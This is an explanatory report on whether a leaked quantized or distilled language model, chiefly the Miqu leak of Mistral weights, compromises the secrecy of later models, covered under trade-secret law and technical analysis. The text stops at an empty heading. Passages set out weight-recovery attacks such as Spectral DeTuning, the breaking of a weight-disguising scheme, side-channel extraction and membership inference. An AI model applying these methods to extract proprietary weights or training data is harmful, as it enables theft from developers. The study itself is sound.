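# Whether Leaking an Older or Compressed AI Model Compromises the Secrecy of Later Models and Training Methods

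## Leaked models and the secrets behind them

Companies that build large language models usually keep some of their work secret, such as the model files or the data and methods behind them. Sometimes one version leaks, perhaps an old or compressed one, while the newer models and the methods stay inside the company. How far the leaked file compromises the rest depends partly on what an outsider can learn from it and partly on trade-secret law. The leak of a model called miqu-1-70b in January 2024 raises both the technical and the legal question.

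### The Miqu leak

VentureBeat reported that a user named "Miqu Dev" posted the model, *miqu-1-70b*, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, around January 28, and that someone linked to it on the message board 4chan the same day. The upload consisted of a readme and three files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, which hold the same model at three levels of compression. The uploader gave almost no other information.

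Users had a few clues to its maker. The readme specified a prompt format (the layout for a user's message to the model) that matched the one used by Mistral AI, a Paris company. The name looked like a contraction of "Mistral quantized", as Second State's *miqu 1 70b* explained. The model also performed suspiciously well. Second State cited one tester's result that placed it just behind Mistral Medium, the strongest model Mistral sold at the time. Mistral had not released the weights for Mistral Medium.

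According to Hugging Face's *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* page, one user who looked more closely at the file found that Miqu could take in about 32,000 tokens (fragments of text) at once and had a position setting of 1,000,000. This setting governs how a model keeps track of the order of text. Models built on Llama 2, which Meta had released openly, normally have a setting of 10,000. The only exceptions the user knew of were Meta's own CodeLlama models, so the user checked whether Miqu was one of those. Lowering the setting to 10,000 raised Miqu's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 4.65 to 5.34 on a sample of Wikipedia text. The same change lowered CodeLlama 70B's perplexity from 9.79 to 6.57. The user established from this difference that Miqu was not a CodeLlama model, using the most heavily compressed of the three Miqu files.

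On January 31 Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had "trained and distributed quite openly". Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2 to get started quickly with a few customers, and had finished pretraining on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first language model. The edit history of miqudev's page also has a change from Mensch's account, titled "Might consider attribution". Mistral seemed to have no plans to get the files removed, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Removal would probably have achieved little, because when one user called for it in the Hugging Face thread *Ethical issue(s)*, others promised to upload the model again.

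Outsiders could have worked out the ancestry without Mensch's help. A year later, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) confirmed it from the weights alone. The test relies on the fact that units inside a layer of a neural network can swap places without changing what the network computes. There is therefore no reason for two networks that started from different random numbers to have similar units in the same positions. When a model is trained further from another, similar units do stay in the same positions, because the extra training adjusts the parent's units without moving them. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and measures how well the pairing follows the original order. For Miqu and Llama 2 70B, the probability of such a close match by chance was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of how small a number the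 computer could represent. For Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained separately, it was 0.571. The leak contained only compressed files, so the test must have used a reconstruction from one of them.

Mistral still had Mistral Medium on sale after the leak, and Mensch added that the company had "made good progress since". How much Mistral lost depends largely on how the leaked model was related to Mistral Medium, which Mensch did not explain. If Medium was developed from the same weights, outsiders now had something like an early version of the product. They had much less if Mistral had trained Medium from scratch, though the same engineers may well have used some of the same data and techniques both times.

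### What a model file contains

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions that a computer applies to text after turning it into numbers. The weights are the numbers the computer multiplies by, and the "70b" in Miqu's name means it has about 70 billion of them. Training sets the weights automatically by running text through the network and adjusting every weight slightly so that the network gets better at predicting the next token.

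Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training in case a machine fails or a later version turns out worse. The model a company sells is the checkpoint it chose, and it may have hundreds of others stored.

The first and most general stage of training produces the base model, which can continue a passage of text but has no settled habit of answering questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or a reasoner, for example by training it on sample conversations or on problems with answers that a program can check. This second stage has grown in importance. The second International AI Safety Report, in a passage that the blog post *AI Safety* (2026) quotes, attributes an increasing part of recent gains to techniques that developers apply after initial training. A leaked base model may then miss much of what makes the finished product good. A leaked assistant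 has the effects of post-training in its weights, but comes without the procedure. (Miqu is an odd case, since Mistral's own first stage started from another company's finished weights.)

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the file smaller and the weights less exact. The largest Miqu file is roughly a third the size of an ordinary 16-bit copy. Hugging Face's *added NOMERGE license* page shows that a user converted it back to 16-bit format and that the result runs on standard Llama software, but conversion does not restore the lost precision. In *Miqu / Mistral Medium f16 / bf16 weights*, Nexesenex later asked Mistral to publish the full-precision version, which suggests it was not already in circulation. People could still build on the approximate copy. In *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, wolfram offers for download a 103-billion-weight model that stacks three overlapping stretches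 of Miqu's 80 layers.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student picks up some of the teacher's behavior but typically has its own weights, and it may have a different architecture. Zhu and colleagues count a student trained from its own random starting weights as independent of its teacher, however closely it imitates. Leaking the student is therefore different in kind from leaking a quantized copy of the teacher, even if the two files are the same size.

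Weights are unusable without knowing how to arrange them, so a release normally includes a few small files alongside them. The listing for Mistral AI's *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B*, a model that Mistral later released on purpose, is typical. It totals 267 gigabytes, nearly all of it weights. The configuration file is less than 2 kilobytes and holds the settings that software needs to rebuild the network, such as the number and width of its layers. The tokenizer, the fixed list of text fragments through which the model reads and writes, is 17 megabytes. The listing also includes a template for laying out conversations and a suggested system prompt. Miqu's uploader did not post separate configuration and tokenizer files because the GGUF format stores the settings and the tokenizer with the weights. A program that loads the model prints them at startup, as a log in the thread *Tokenizer issues?*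 shows for a model derived from Miqu. Miqu's tokenizer revealed nothing new, since the sample code on Hugging Face's *miqu 1 70b sf GPTQ* page uses the one from Llama 2.

Neither the leak nor the deliberate release included training data, training code or logs. This is normal, and advocates of open AI have listed what is usually missing. LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2025) sorts a model's components into three classes. The least demanding class includes the architecture and final weights, which are enough to use the model, adapt it or build a product on it. The middle class adds training code. The most demanding class adds the datasets, the code that prepared them and the intermediate checkpoints, and it is the only class for which the specification lists "reproduction of a similar model" among the things a recipient can do. *The Model Openness Framework*,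 the paper that proposed the scheme, observes that many models billed as open source lack the components needed for reproduction. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI also requires the code for training and data preparation, in addition to the weights.

Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0* makes the same distinction from the user's side. Someone who wants to run a model asks for its weights, while someone who wants to make another one asks what data, optimizer and settings the developer used. LF AI & Data's list has no entry for failed experiments, although knowing which ideas did not work could save a competitor a good deal of computing time. A finished model contains no record of those experiments.

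### What the law calls a trade secret

The legal protection for model weights is uncertain. On the page for the 103-billion-weight model, its uploader, wolfram, argues that a machine produced the weights, so nobody holds copyright in them and nobody can restrict their use. That opinion has no legal authority, but attorneys quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* also see gaps. They say companies are turning to trade-secret suits partly because other intellectual-property protection for AI is relatively scarce.

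The US federal definition of a trade secret is in section 1839(3) of title 18 of the United States Code, which GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* prints in full. It applies in both civil suits and prosecutions. A trade secret must first be information, and almost any kind qualifies. The text covers business, scientific, technical and engineering information, including formulas, methods, processes and codes, whether tangible or not and however stored. Weights on a disk seem to fit easily, as does a training method that a few engineers remember but haven't written down.

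The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep that information secret. Those measures need not be perfect, and giving copies to customers does not necessarily end protection, since the same statute provides for people who hold a secret under a duty to protect it. Some developers still give out copies. *Medium is the new large* (Willison, 2025) points out that customers could run Mistral Medium 3 on their own machines, although it was a closed model when it came out in 2025. In the Miqu case, the evidence of reasonable measures is mixed. *A Practical Guide to Protecting AI Models with Trade Secrets* (Ghiam and Pauling, 2025) recommends watermarking as a way to trace unauthorized access, and Mistral had watermarked the copy. But the phrase "distributed quite openly" would help a defendant argue that Mistral's measures were inadequate.

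The remaining element is that the information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means. In 2016 Congress changed the statute's description of those people from "the public" to "another person who can obtain economic value" from disclosing or using the information. For an AI developer, that mostly means rival developers, so a technique that every competing laboratory knows is not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the field has heard of it.

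A trade secret's owner can sue for misappropriation, which includes acquiring the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. It also includes disclosing or using the secret without consent after getting it improperly or having reason to know that it came through a theft or a breach of confidence. Improper means include theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation. This exception becomes important once people who are good at taking models apart have a leaked file. The customer's employee in the Miqu case may well have breached a duty, though Mensch's statement did not mention the terms the customer had agreed to. Courts have decided few cases, if any, about leaked model weights, so any argument here has to rely on disputes over software and engineering.

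### Four candidate secrets

Both tests in the definition, reasonable measures and economic value, apply to "the information", not to a company's technology in general. To sue, Mistral would have to name particular things it knew and others did not, rather than claim "our AI" as a secret. Ghiam and Pauling likewise advise owners to decide which aspects of a model are protectable, such as the data, the algorithm or the fine-tuning process, and then guard those. A leaked model involves four possible secrets, which are worth considering separately.

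The exact weights are the most obvious secret. People who downloaded Miqu got a close approximation of one model's weights. That does not give them a successor's weights, which are different even if the two sets are related.

The architecture, or design of the network, is the easiest secret to lose in a leak because software needs it to run the model. Mistral had almost nothing to lose because it had taken its design from Llama 2, which was already public. A developer with an unusual design would have more to lose.

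The Miqu upload included neither the training texts nor the proportions in which the developer mixed them. Both shaped the weights, however, so they may have left traces that a patient investigator can find.

The training recipe covers the settings, the order of stages and the procedures, including how the developer selected its data. Mensch volunteered one part of Mistral's recipe, that the company had started from Llama 2 and trained further. Zhu and colleagues later showed that the weights would have revealed this anyway. But nobody could have used the weights to find the date pretraining ended.

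Judging each piece of information separately helps the developer, because leaking an old model's weights does not make its data mixture public. It also hurts the developer, because information that becomes public is no longer secret for any model that uses it. If Mistral had used the same data mixture for the leaked model and Mistral Medium, and someone had worked it out from the leak and published it, the mixture would no longer be secret for Medium either, even though none of Medium's files had leaked.

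A developer could argue that a wrongful leak does not end the secrecy of the leaked file itself, but that is a separate legal question. In the worst case for the developer, the file counts as public, and the secrecy of its later models and training methods then depends on how much a competent rival can work out from the file.

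## Quantized copies and what they keep of the original weights

What a rival can learn from a quantized copy depends on how coarsely the developer rounded the weights. Rounding permanently discards digits, but a model can lose most of the digits in its weights and still perform nearly as well.

### How the rounding works

Quantization software splits a model's weights into small groups. The standard formats in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, use groups of 32 (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*). The software picks a scale s for each group, often from the group's largest weight, so that the whole group fits the available range. It then divides each weight w by s and rounds to the nearest integer, q = round(w/s). The file keeps only q and s, and the software uses s·q in place of w when it runs the model.

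Suppose the scale is 0.1 and one weight is 0.234. Dividing the weight by the scale gives 2.34, which rounds to 2, and the software later multiplies 2 by the scale to get 0.2. Every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 is stored as 2, so the holder of the file learns only that the original lay in that range. Four bits allow 16 integers, from −8 to 7 in the simplest format, so weights that share this scale can take values from −0.8 to 0.7.

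The error is at most half the step s, or 0.05 in this example. If errors are spread evenly over that range, as Kurt assumes, their variance is s²/12, so a typical error here is about 0.03. Adding one bit halves the step and therefore the typical error. Smaller groups also reduce error, because an unusually large weight then coarsens the grid for fewer neighbors.

At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 GB. At 4 bits they take up 35 GB, plus the scales. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, or about 4.4 GB, for a total of about 39.4 GB. The 4-bit Miqu file that miqudev uploaded is slightly larger, at 41.4 GB or about 4.7 bits per weight, because its format stores extra numbers for each group of weights and keeps some parts of the network at higher precision. The "2-bit" and "5-bit" files also work out to more than their labels indicate, at about 2.9 and 5.6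 bits per weight.

### Why nobody can read the lost digits back

The 16-bit format FP16 can represent about 820 numbers between 0.15 and 0.25, and any of them could be the original weight behind the stored 2. The same ambiguity affects billions of other weights. An outsider who can query the original model through a paid service can't narrow down the original values much further, because each answer depends on an enormous number of weights.

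*Kraken* (2026), a study of how to read weights from a chip's electromagnetic emissions, points out one exception. If the largest weight in a group sets the group's scale, the scale reveals that weight. With groups of 32, this exposes about 3% of the weights, and this step requires only the file's format, not the chip. Miqu's format often rounds the scales too, which would make even those weights approximate.

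Rounding discards information that methods for disguising the weights keep in another form. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) describes an attack on one such method, TaylorMLP, which publishes weights in a mathematically transformed form. Because the transformation keeps the information, the attack could recover most of the transformed weights to within 1%. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor for the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. For a weight of 0.234, an error of 1% is about 0.002, compared with up to 0.05 in the rounding example.

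A second quantized copy of the same model narrows the range if its grid is different. With a scale of 0.09, the weight 0.234 becomes 3, so it must lie between 0.225 and 0.315. Someone who also has the first copy knows that it lies below 0.25, which leaves a range a quarter as wide as before. Someone could in principle combine the three Miqu files in the same way, though the 5-bit file already has most of the information. Even a dozen copies would not reveal every digit of the original weights.

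### Why the model still works

Rounding moves some weights up and others down, so the errors partly cancel when the network adds up thousands of products. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that larger models usually tolerate coarse rounding better than small ones, and attributes this to redundancy among their weights.

How much damage harms a model also depends on where it falls. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) removed the strongest patterns from each weight matrix, by default only four per matrix. Llama 3's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 8,793, and its output would have been useless. Rounding adds small errors to those patterns but leaves them in place.

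Kurt quantized the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model in 13 ways and ran each version on five benchmarks. The table gives the average score and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require several steps.

| Version | Reduction in file size | Average score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | 69.47 | 77.63 |
| 8-bit | 47% | 69.41 | 77.48 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M, the type in the Miqu leak) | 69% | 69.15 | 77.41 |
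| 3-bit, largest variant | 73% | 68.78 | 74.07 |
| 3-bit, smallest variant | 77% | 65.49 | 68.31 |

The differences at 4 bits and above are small enough to be noise, and one 5-bit version scored slightly higher than the original. Real losses begin at 3 bits, mainly in mathematics. Scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, barely changed at any setting.

Results at 2 bits are much worse. *Any-Rate* (2026) tested a new quantization method on four models with 3 to 14 billion weights. On average, the models kept 95% of their 16-bit accuracy at 3.5 bits but only 69% at 2 bits, although the method did better at 2 bits than every alternative tested. Miqu's smallest file is between 2 and 3.5 bits, and a 70-billion-weight model probably loses less accuracy than these smaller ones.

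A copy with more bits can, however, be less accurate than one with fewer. In a test on Finnish patient records, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 scored 95.3% at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, while its peak memory use fell from 148.2 to 53.6 GB. An 8-bit version of the same model scored 65.1%. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) attributes such differences to the model's design and the quantization scheme. Anyone assessing a leak therefore has to test the actual file.

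Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, which give small errors more chances to accumulate. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports that 4-bit weights are lossless with the right method, but finds larger losses on harder tasks and in models trained by reinforcement learning. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports an average score of 63.5 for one reasoning model at 16 bits. Two common quantization methods gave 65.2 and 62.2 at 4 bits, then 56.0 and 57.3 at 3 bits. At 3 bits the model also reasoned about 22% longer, and its accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 45.6% to 30.0%. A rival using a 3-bit copy would therefore need more computing and get less accurate answers.

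Rare strings that a model has memorized seem more fragile than its general abilities. *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (2026) describes small models fine-tuned on planted secrets. Two 4-bit methods changed 0% and 0.3% of the tokens in a routine continuation, but the rounding error interfered more with the planted secrets, and a third method stopped the model from reproducing them at all. Quantized models can still reveal what was in their training data. *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that membership inference, which tests whether a particular item was in the training data, works nearly as well at 4 to 8 bits as at full precision. Only rounding to about 2 bits made it much less effective, and that also made the models much less useful.

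Compressing a model gives its developer little protection if the compressed copy leaks. *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (2026) warns against treating quantization as a defense, because most of the model's knowledge survives it.

### Converting a copy back to 16 bits

The 16-bit version of Miqu on Hugging Face was made from the 5-bit file, the most precise of the three. To make such a version, a program multiplies each stored integer by its scale and writes the product as a 16-bit number. The weight from the earlier example, originally 0.234, would still be 0.2, only stored with more decimal places. The file grows back to about 140 GB but regains none of the lost precision.

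Converting the quantized weights to 16-bit is still useful because most software for training and modifying models expects 16-bit weights. A user has also quantized the 16-bit Miqu again, in the GPTQ format, so that version has rounding errors from both quantizations.

A file's format is therefore poor evidence of its precision. Unsloth's *gpt-oss-20b-GGUF* page offers a 16-bit version of an OpenAI model and describes it as unquantized, although its weights were converted from a 4-bit format. An examiner could usually recognize a converted file because the weights in each group take only a small set of regularly spaced values, which would be very unlikely in an ordinary 16-bit model.

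In that case, though, Unsloth had no better version to start from. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI post-trained the models with most of their weights already in a format of 4.25 bits each. The larger model has 116.8 billion weights and fits in 60.8 GiB. *Kimi K3*, with 2.8 trillion weights, also has 4-bit weights. NVIDIA says the model's developer applied the rounding during training, from supervised fine-tuning onward, so that the model adapted to it.

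OpenAI and Kimi K3's developer released these files on purpose. If a closed model of this kind leaked, the 4-bit file would contain the same weights the developer uses to serve its customers, though the developer might still have more precise weights from training.

### Pruned copies

Pruning shrinks a model by deleting weights instead of rounding them. For example, each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 parallel blocks called "experts", and the model uses four of them for each token. An experimental variant keeps 21 experts per layer, chosen by how often the model used them on certain tasks. Based on OpenAI's parameter counts, this removes roughly 6.6 billion of the model's 20.9 billion weights.

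Unless the developer trains the model again after pruning it, the remaining weights keep their exact original values. A leaked pruned copy therefore reveals those weights exactly but not the deleted experts, which the developer could still call secret. A leaked quantized copy reveals approximate values for all the original weights.

### What several derivatives reveal together

Developers often make several versions of one base model. An outsider who obtains a few of them can sometimes calculate the base model's weights, even if the base model never left the company. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed this in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* for models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weight matrices fixed and adds corrections to them.

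The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Its rank, the number of independent patterns it can contain, is at most their shared inner dimension r. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a correction of rank 16 can change all 16.8 million entries, but about 131,000 numbers determine it completely. The developer can add the correction to the original matrix W and distribute the sum, W′ = W + BA, which looks like any other weight matrix.

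One such sum does not reveal W, because an outsider cannot tell which part is the correction. With several sums, the outsider knows that they all contain the same W and that each differs from it by something simple. The method, Spectral DeTuning, works as follows:

1. Average the derivatives to get a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each derivative and keep only the r strongest patterns in the difference. This is the estimated correction.
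3. Subtract each estimated correction from its derivative and average the results, which gives a better guess at W.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops changing.

The attacker doesn't need to have training data, run the model, or know the rank r in advance. Subtracting one derivative's weights from another's cancels W and leaves only the two corrections, whose ranks limit the rank of the difference. Horwitz and colleagues compared all the pairs and found the correct ranks in every one of hundreds of combinations. The same comparison identifies a model that comes from a different base, because its difference from the others is not low-rank.

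The method recovered Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, from five derivatives on a public website. On a measure of visual difference, where zero means identical, images from the recovered model scored 0.009 against the original's. Averaging the five derivatives instead gave 0.482. For Mistral-7B, an open language model, the method needed 12 derivatives after ordinary fine-tuning and 8 after a further stage that tuned the model to human preferences. It took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

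Ahn and colleagues still treated Spectral DeTuning as the state of the art in 2026, two years after these results, when they tested a defense. Their system removes the strongest patterns of the base model from the distributed file and gives them only to authorized users, inside encrypted corrections. Spectral DeTuning failed to recover the weights from such files, even with many derivatives. Retraining restored more of the model's abilities. With 100,000 training samples, it raised the score for how well images matched their captions from 0.118 to 0.231, compared with 0.267 for the original model. The defense seems to protect the exact weights better than the model's abilities.

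Horwitz and colleagues did not solve the case of full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change freely, and thought it was probably the hardest. An outsider may not need to solve it, since a fully fine-tuned model is usually close to its base. *ZipLLM* (2025) compared three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with the original, weight by weight, and found only minor changes. Models trained separately differed far more, even with the same architecture.

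*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports that fine-tuning moved one model's weights a total distance of 6.34, about 0.4% of their original length of 1,427.2 on the same measure. In the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, 81% of the values stayed identical to the last bit, compared with only 2% to 7% elsewhere in the network. Someone with two models fine-tuned from the same original could guess which values had never changed by finding those that match in both.

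Quantized derivatives would make all of this harder. If weights follow a bell curve, 4-bit rounding in groups of 32 shifts each weight by about 9% of the typical weight's size, roughly twenty times the shift from fine-tuning in that example. Unlike LoRA corrections, the rounding errors are not low-rank, so Spectral DeTuning could not separate them cleanly from W. Averaging many copies would reduce the errors but probably not recover the exact base weights.

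### Whether the exact weights are still secret

A developer that lost only a quantized copy can truthfully say that nobody outside has the full-precision weights. But a trade secret must also be valuable because it is secret. On Kurt's benchmarks, the 16-bit model scored 0.3 points higher than a 4-bit copy. A rival with the copy can sell nearly the same service and run it on cheaper machines, so keeping the full-precision weights secret may have little commercial value.

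The missing digits may still have some value. They would give a rival a cleaner starting point for further training, and the user who asked Mistral for the full-precision Miqu evidently thought they were worth having. A software company that distributes a program's object code, the version a computer runs, but withholds the source code has a stronger argument that it has kept something valuable secret. Programmers can use source code to understand and change the program, whereas the extra digits of a weight wouldn't help them understand how the model works.

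The developer's position is stronger when the leaked copy is more heavily quantized. If the only leaked file were a 2-bit version that had lost a third of its accuracy, the developer could argue that rivals have a much worse model than the one it sells. It could hardly argue this after a leak of a good 8-bit version.

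## Distilled variants and what they show about the larger model

Unlike a quantized copy, a distilled variant may contain none of the larger model's weights, so what it reveals depends largely on how the developer trained it.

### How a developer distills its own model

In the simpler method, the developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them and trains the student using only the text of the answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as the sum of −log P_S over every token the teacher wrote, where P_S is the probability the student assigns to that token.

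A developer with the teacher in-house can also use the probabilities behind each word. At every position a language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, describes training smaller models on the whole list. The loss at each position is

L = −Σₓ P_T(x | context) · log P_S(x | context)

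where x runs over every token in the vocabulary, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The loss is lowest when the two lists match. Some developers minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which differs from L only by an amount the student can't change.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and the teacher model ranks three possible next words. Two student models also rank the teacher's top word first, but student B reverses the order of the other two.

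| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| bed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| roof | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Loss if the teacher's text has "sofa" | – | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Loss on the full distribution | – | 0.75 | 1.07 |

The single word gives both students the same loss, so training on it can't distinguish them, while the full distribution penalizes student B at once. Text would also correct student B eventually, but only if the teacher continued the same sentence, or very similar ones, many times. *A Cohesive Distillation Architecture for Neural Language Models* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a teacher labels a text as being about a husky. The teacher still gives some probability to "cat" and almost none to "car", and the student can learn from these small probabilities that huskies are more like cats than cars.

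### What a leaked student contains

Anyone with a leaked student can run it and study its behavior, which reproduces the teacher's only partially and unevenly. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes three base models, with 14, 8 and 3 billion weights, that Mistral distilled from its 24-billion-weight Mistral Small 3.1. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the teacher scored 79.3 and the students scored 74.9, 68.1 and 59.2. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the students scored 67.6, 62.6 and 60.1, all above the teacher's 55.8. A rival with only the smallest student would underestimate the teacher's general knowledge and overestimate its mathematical ability.

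The student often has the teacher's tokenizer too. Training on full distributions is simplest when both models use the same tokenizer, because otherwise their lists of probabilities refer to different tokens. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) distilled between model families in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* and could use only the tokens on which both tokenizers agreed. A leaked student could therefore reveal a secret tokenizer, though some developers publish theirs. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google's open Gemma 4 models use the same tokenizer as its closed Gemini models, with a vocabulary of 262,000 entries.

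The file contains the student's architecture, which doesn't reveal the number or width of the teacher's layers. The student's size doesn't reveal the teacher's size either, because a developer can distill a 3-billion-weight student from a teacher of almost any size. The student also doesn't need to have seen the teacher's training data, since it can learn from new prompts and the teacher's answers to them. But *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023) found that membership inference on the student could still identify some of the teacher's training examples.

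### Students cut out of the teacher

Mistral started each Ministral model from a pruned larger model instead of from random numbers. To make the largest, it ranked the layers of Mistral Small 3.1 by how much each one enlarged the signal passing through it and kept the highest-ranked. It then compressed the signal into fewer dimensions and dropped the least active units inside each layer. After training the result on the parent's full distributions, Mistral pruned it again to start the 8-billion-weight model, and repeated the process for the smallest. The Ministral models needed 1 to 3 trillion tokens of training, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's open Qwen 3 family.

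*Small LLMs* (2026) measured the value of such inherited weights. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on 200 billion tokens, pruned half of it and trained the remainder on another 50 billion. Its perplexity on web text was 14.60, compared with 17.47 for a model trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens and 14.37 for one trained from scratch on 250 billion. The inherited weights therefore preserved nearly all the benefit of the parent's 200 billion tokens of training. A rival who obtains a student of this kind benefits from much of what the developer spent on the larger model.

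The rival still doesn't get the larger model's exact weights, because compressing the signal mixed them together and further training then changed them. The exception is the 410-million-weight image encoder, which Mistral copied from the larger model and froze during training. If the larger model had been secret, a leak of any of the three students would have exposed that encoder's exact weights.

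Mistral turned the base models into assistants by training them on the output distributions of a different teacher, Mistral Medium 3, which it had launched as a closed model. Each assistant therefore has weights that descend from Mistral Small 3.1 and some behavior that comes from Medium 3. Mistral published the assistants under a permissive license, so it evidently did not think they compromised Medium 3's secrecy.

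### Traits that pass between related models

A student that shares its starting weights with the teacher may also pick up traits that never appear in its training text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher instructs a teacher to love cats and has it continue lists of three-digit numbers, then discards any answer that contains anything else. After training on these lists, a student sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal.

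Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student having started from the same weights. Training the student to reproduce the teacher's output then tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, whatever the output is about. They found no such transfer between models that had started from different weights.

Later experiments mostly suggest that traits transfer much more strongly between models built on the same base, though some transfer can occur across bases. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested two students trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. The student built on Llama did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no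 transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open model family.

Tang and colleagues varied one shared property at a time in small open models called Pythia. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in a control group, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A preference can therefore pass from teacher to student without a shared starting point, at least in models this small.

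Abilities can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was a Qwen model that counted letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. A student built on the same model got better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, though it remained far less accurate than the teacher. A student from a different family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its base model's 9.8%.

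The effect is fragile, and researchers disagree about when it occurs. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a LoRA correction, but Tang and colleagues observed it with full training. In Nief and colleagues' tests, it also often disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing.

A developer that removes everything about a sensitive skill from the text used to train a small public version may still pass on traces of the skill if that version started from the teacher's own base model. An outsider who studies the student could then learn something about the teacher that the text did not contain. A student with different starting weights is safer, but only if it trains on text. When Tang and colleagues trained students on full probability distributions, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage, probably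 because the probabilities themselves carried much of the preference.

### Identifying the teacher

The obvious methods give an outsider little help in identifying which larger model an unlabeled small model came from. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of GPT-2, an old and small model, on the output of five larger models and tried to match each student with its teacher. Comparing the similarity of their texts was almost useless, as was checking which candidate teacher best predicted the student's text. One teacher, Gemma, predicted its own student's summaries unusually poorly.

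Wadhwa and colleagues had more success with grammar. They labeled each word with its part of speech and counted the most common sequences of four, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb. A simple classifier using these counts identified the right teacher 51 to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. The students had evidently inherited some of their teachers' sentence patterns, but the classifier was wrong too often to prove much.

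Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got far better results by adding an earlier version of the student as a reference. They collected answers from each candidate teacher and measured how well the student and the reference predicted them:

score = (reference's loss) − (student's loss)

A high score means that training made the student better at predicting that candidate's answers in particular. Subtracting the reference's result corrects for some models' answers being easy for any model to predict.

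The researchers distilled 19 students from three teachers, added a fourth candidate as a decoy, and identified the right teacher every time. The student's loss alone was never enough to identify the teacher when it was Qwen3-8B or gpt-oss-120b. In a follow-up test with one small student, 32 training examples were enough for the right teacher to rank first. The method also picked the right teacher from ten candidates for seven public models that DeepSeek or others had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

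The test was less reliable at deciding whether the true teacher was among the candidates. It confirmed the teacher for 13 of the 19 students. When the researchers excluded the true teacher from both the candidate list and the threshold calculation, the test wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. Using only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning, reduced accuracy in naming the teacher to zero.

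An outsider with a leaked student model can test only teachers they can query, so if the developer distilled the student from an unreleased model, the true teacher won't be among the candidates. The outsider also needs a suitable reference model. If the developer trained the student from scratch, every earlier checkpoint may still be inside the company. Rawat and colleagues had this problem with OpenAI's gpt-oss models. They used a version of GPT-2 as the reference instead and called their conclusion highly uncertain.

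The developer can recognize its own student much more easily, since it has the teacher and can prepare in advance. It can watermark the teacher's text with a faint statistical pattern in word choice, which students pick up in training. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), a test for such traces detected 96 to 100% of the students of each of four watermarked teachers.

### Small models taken from devices

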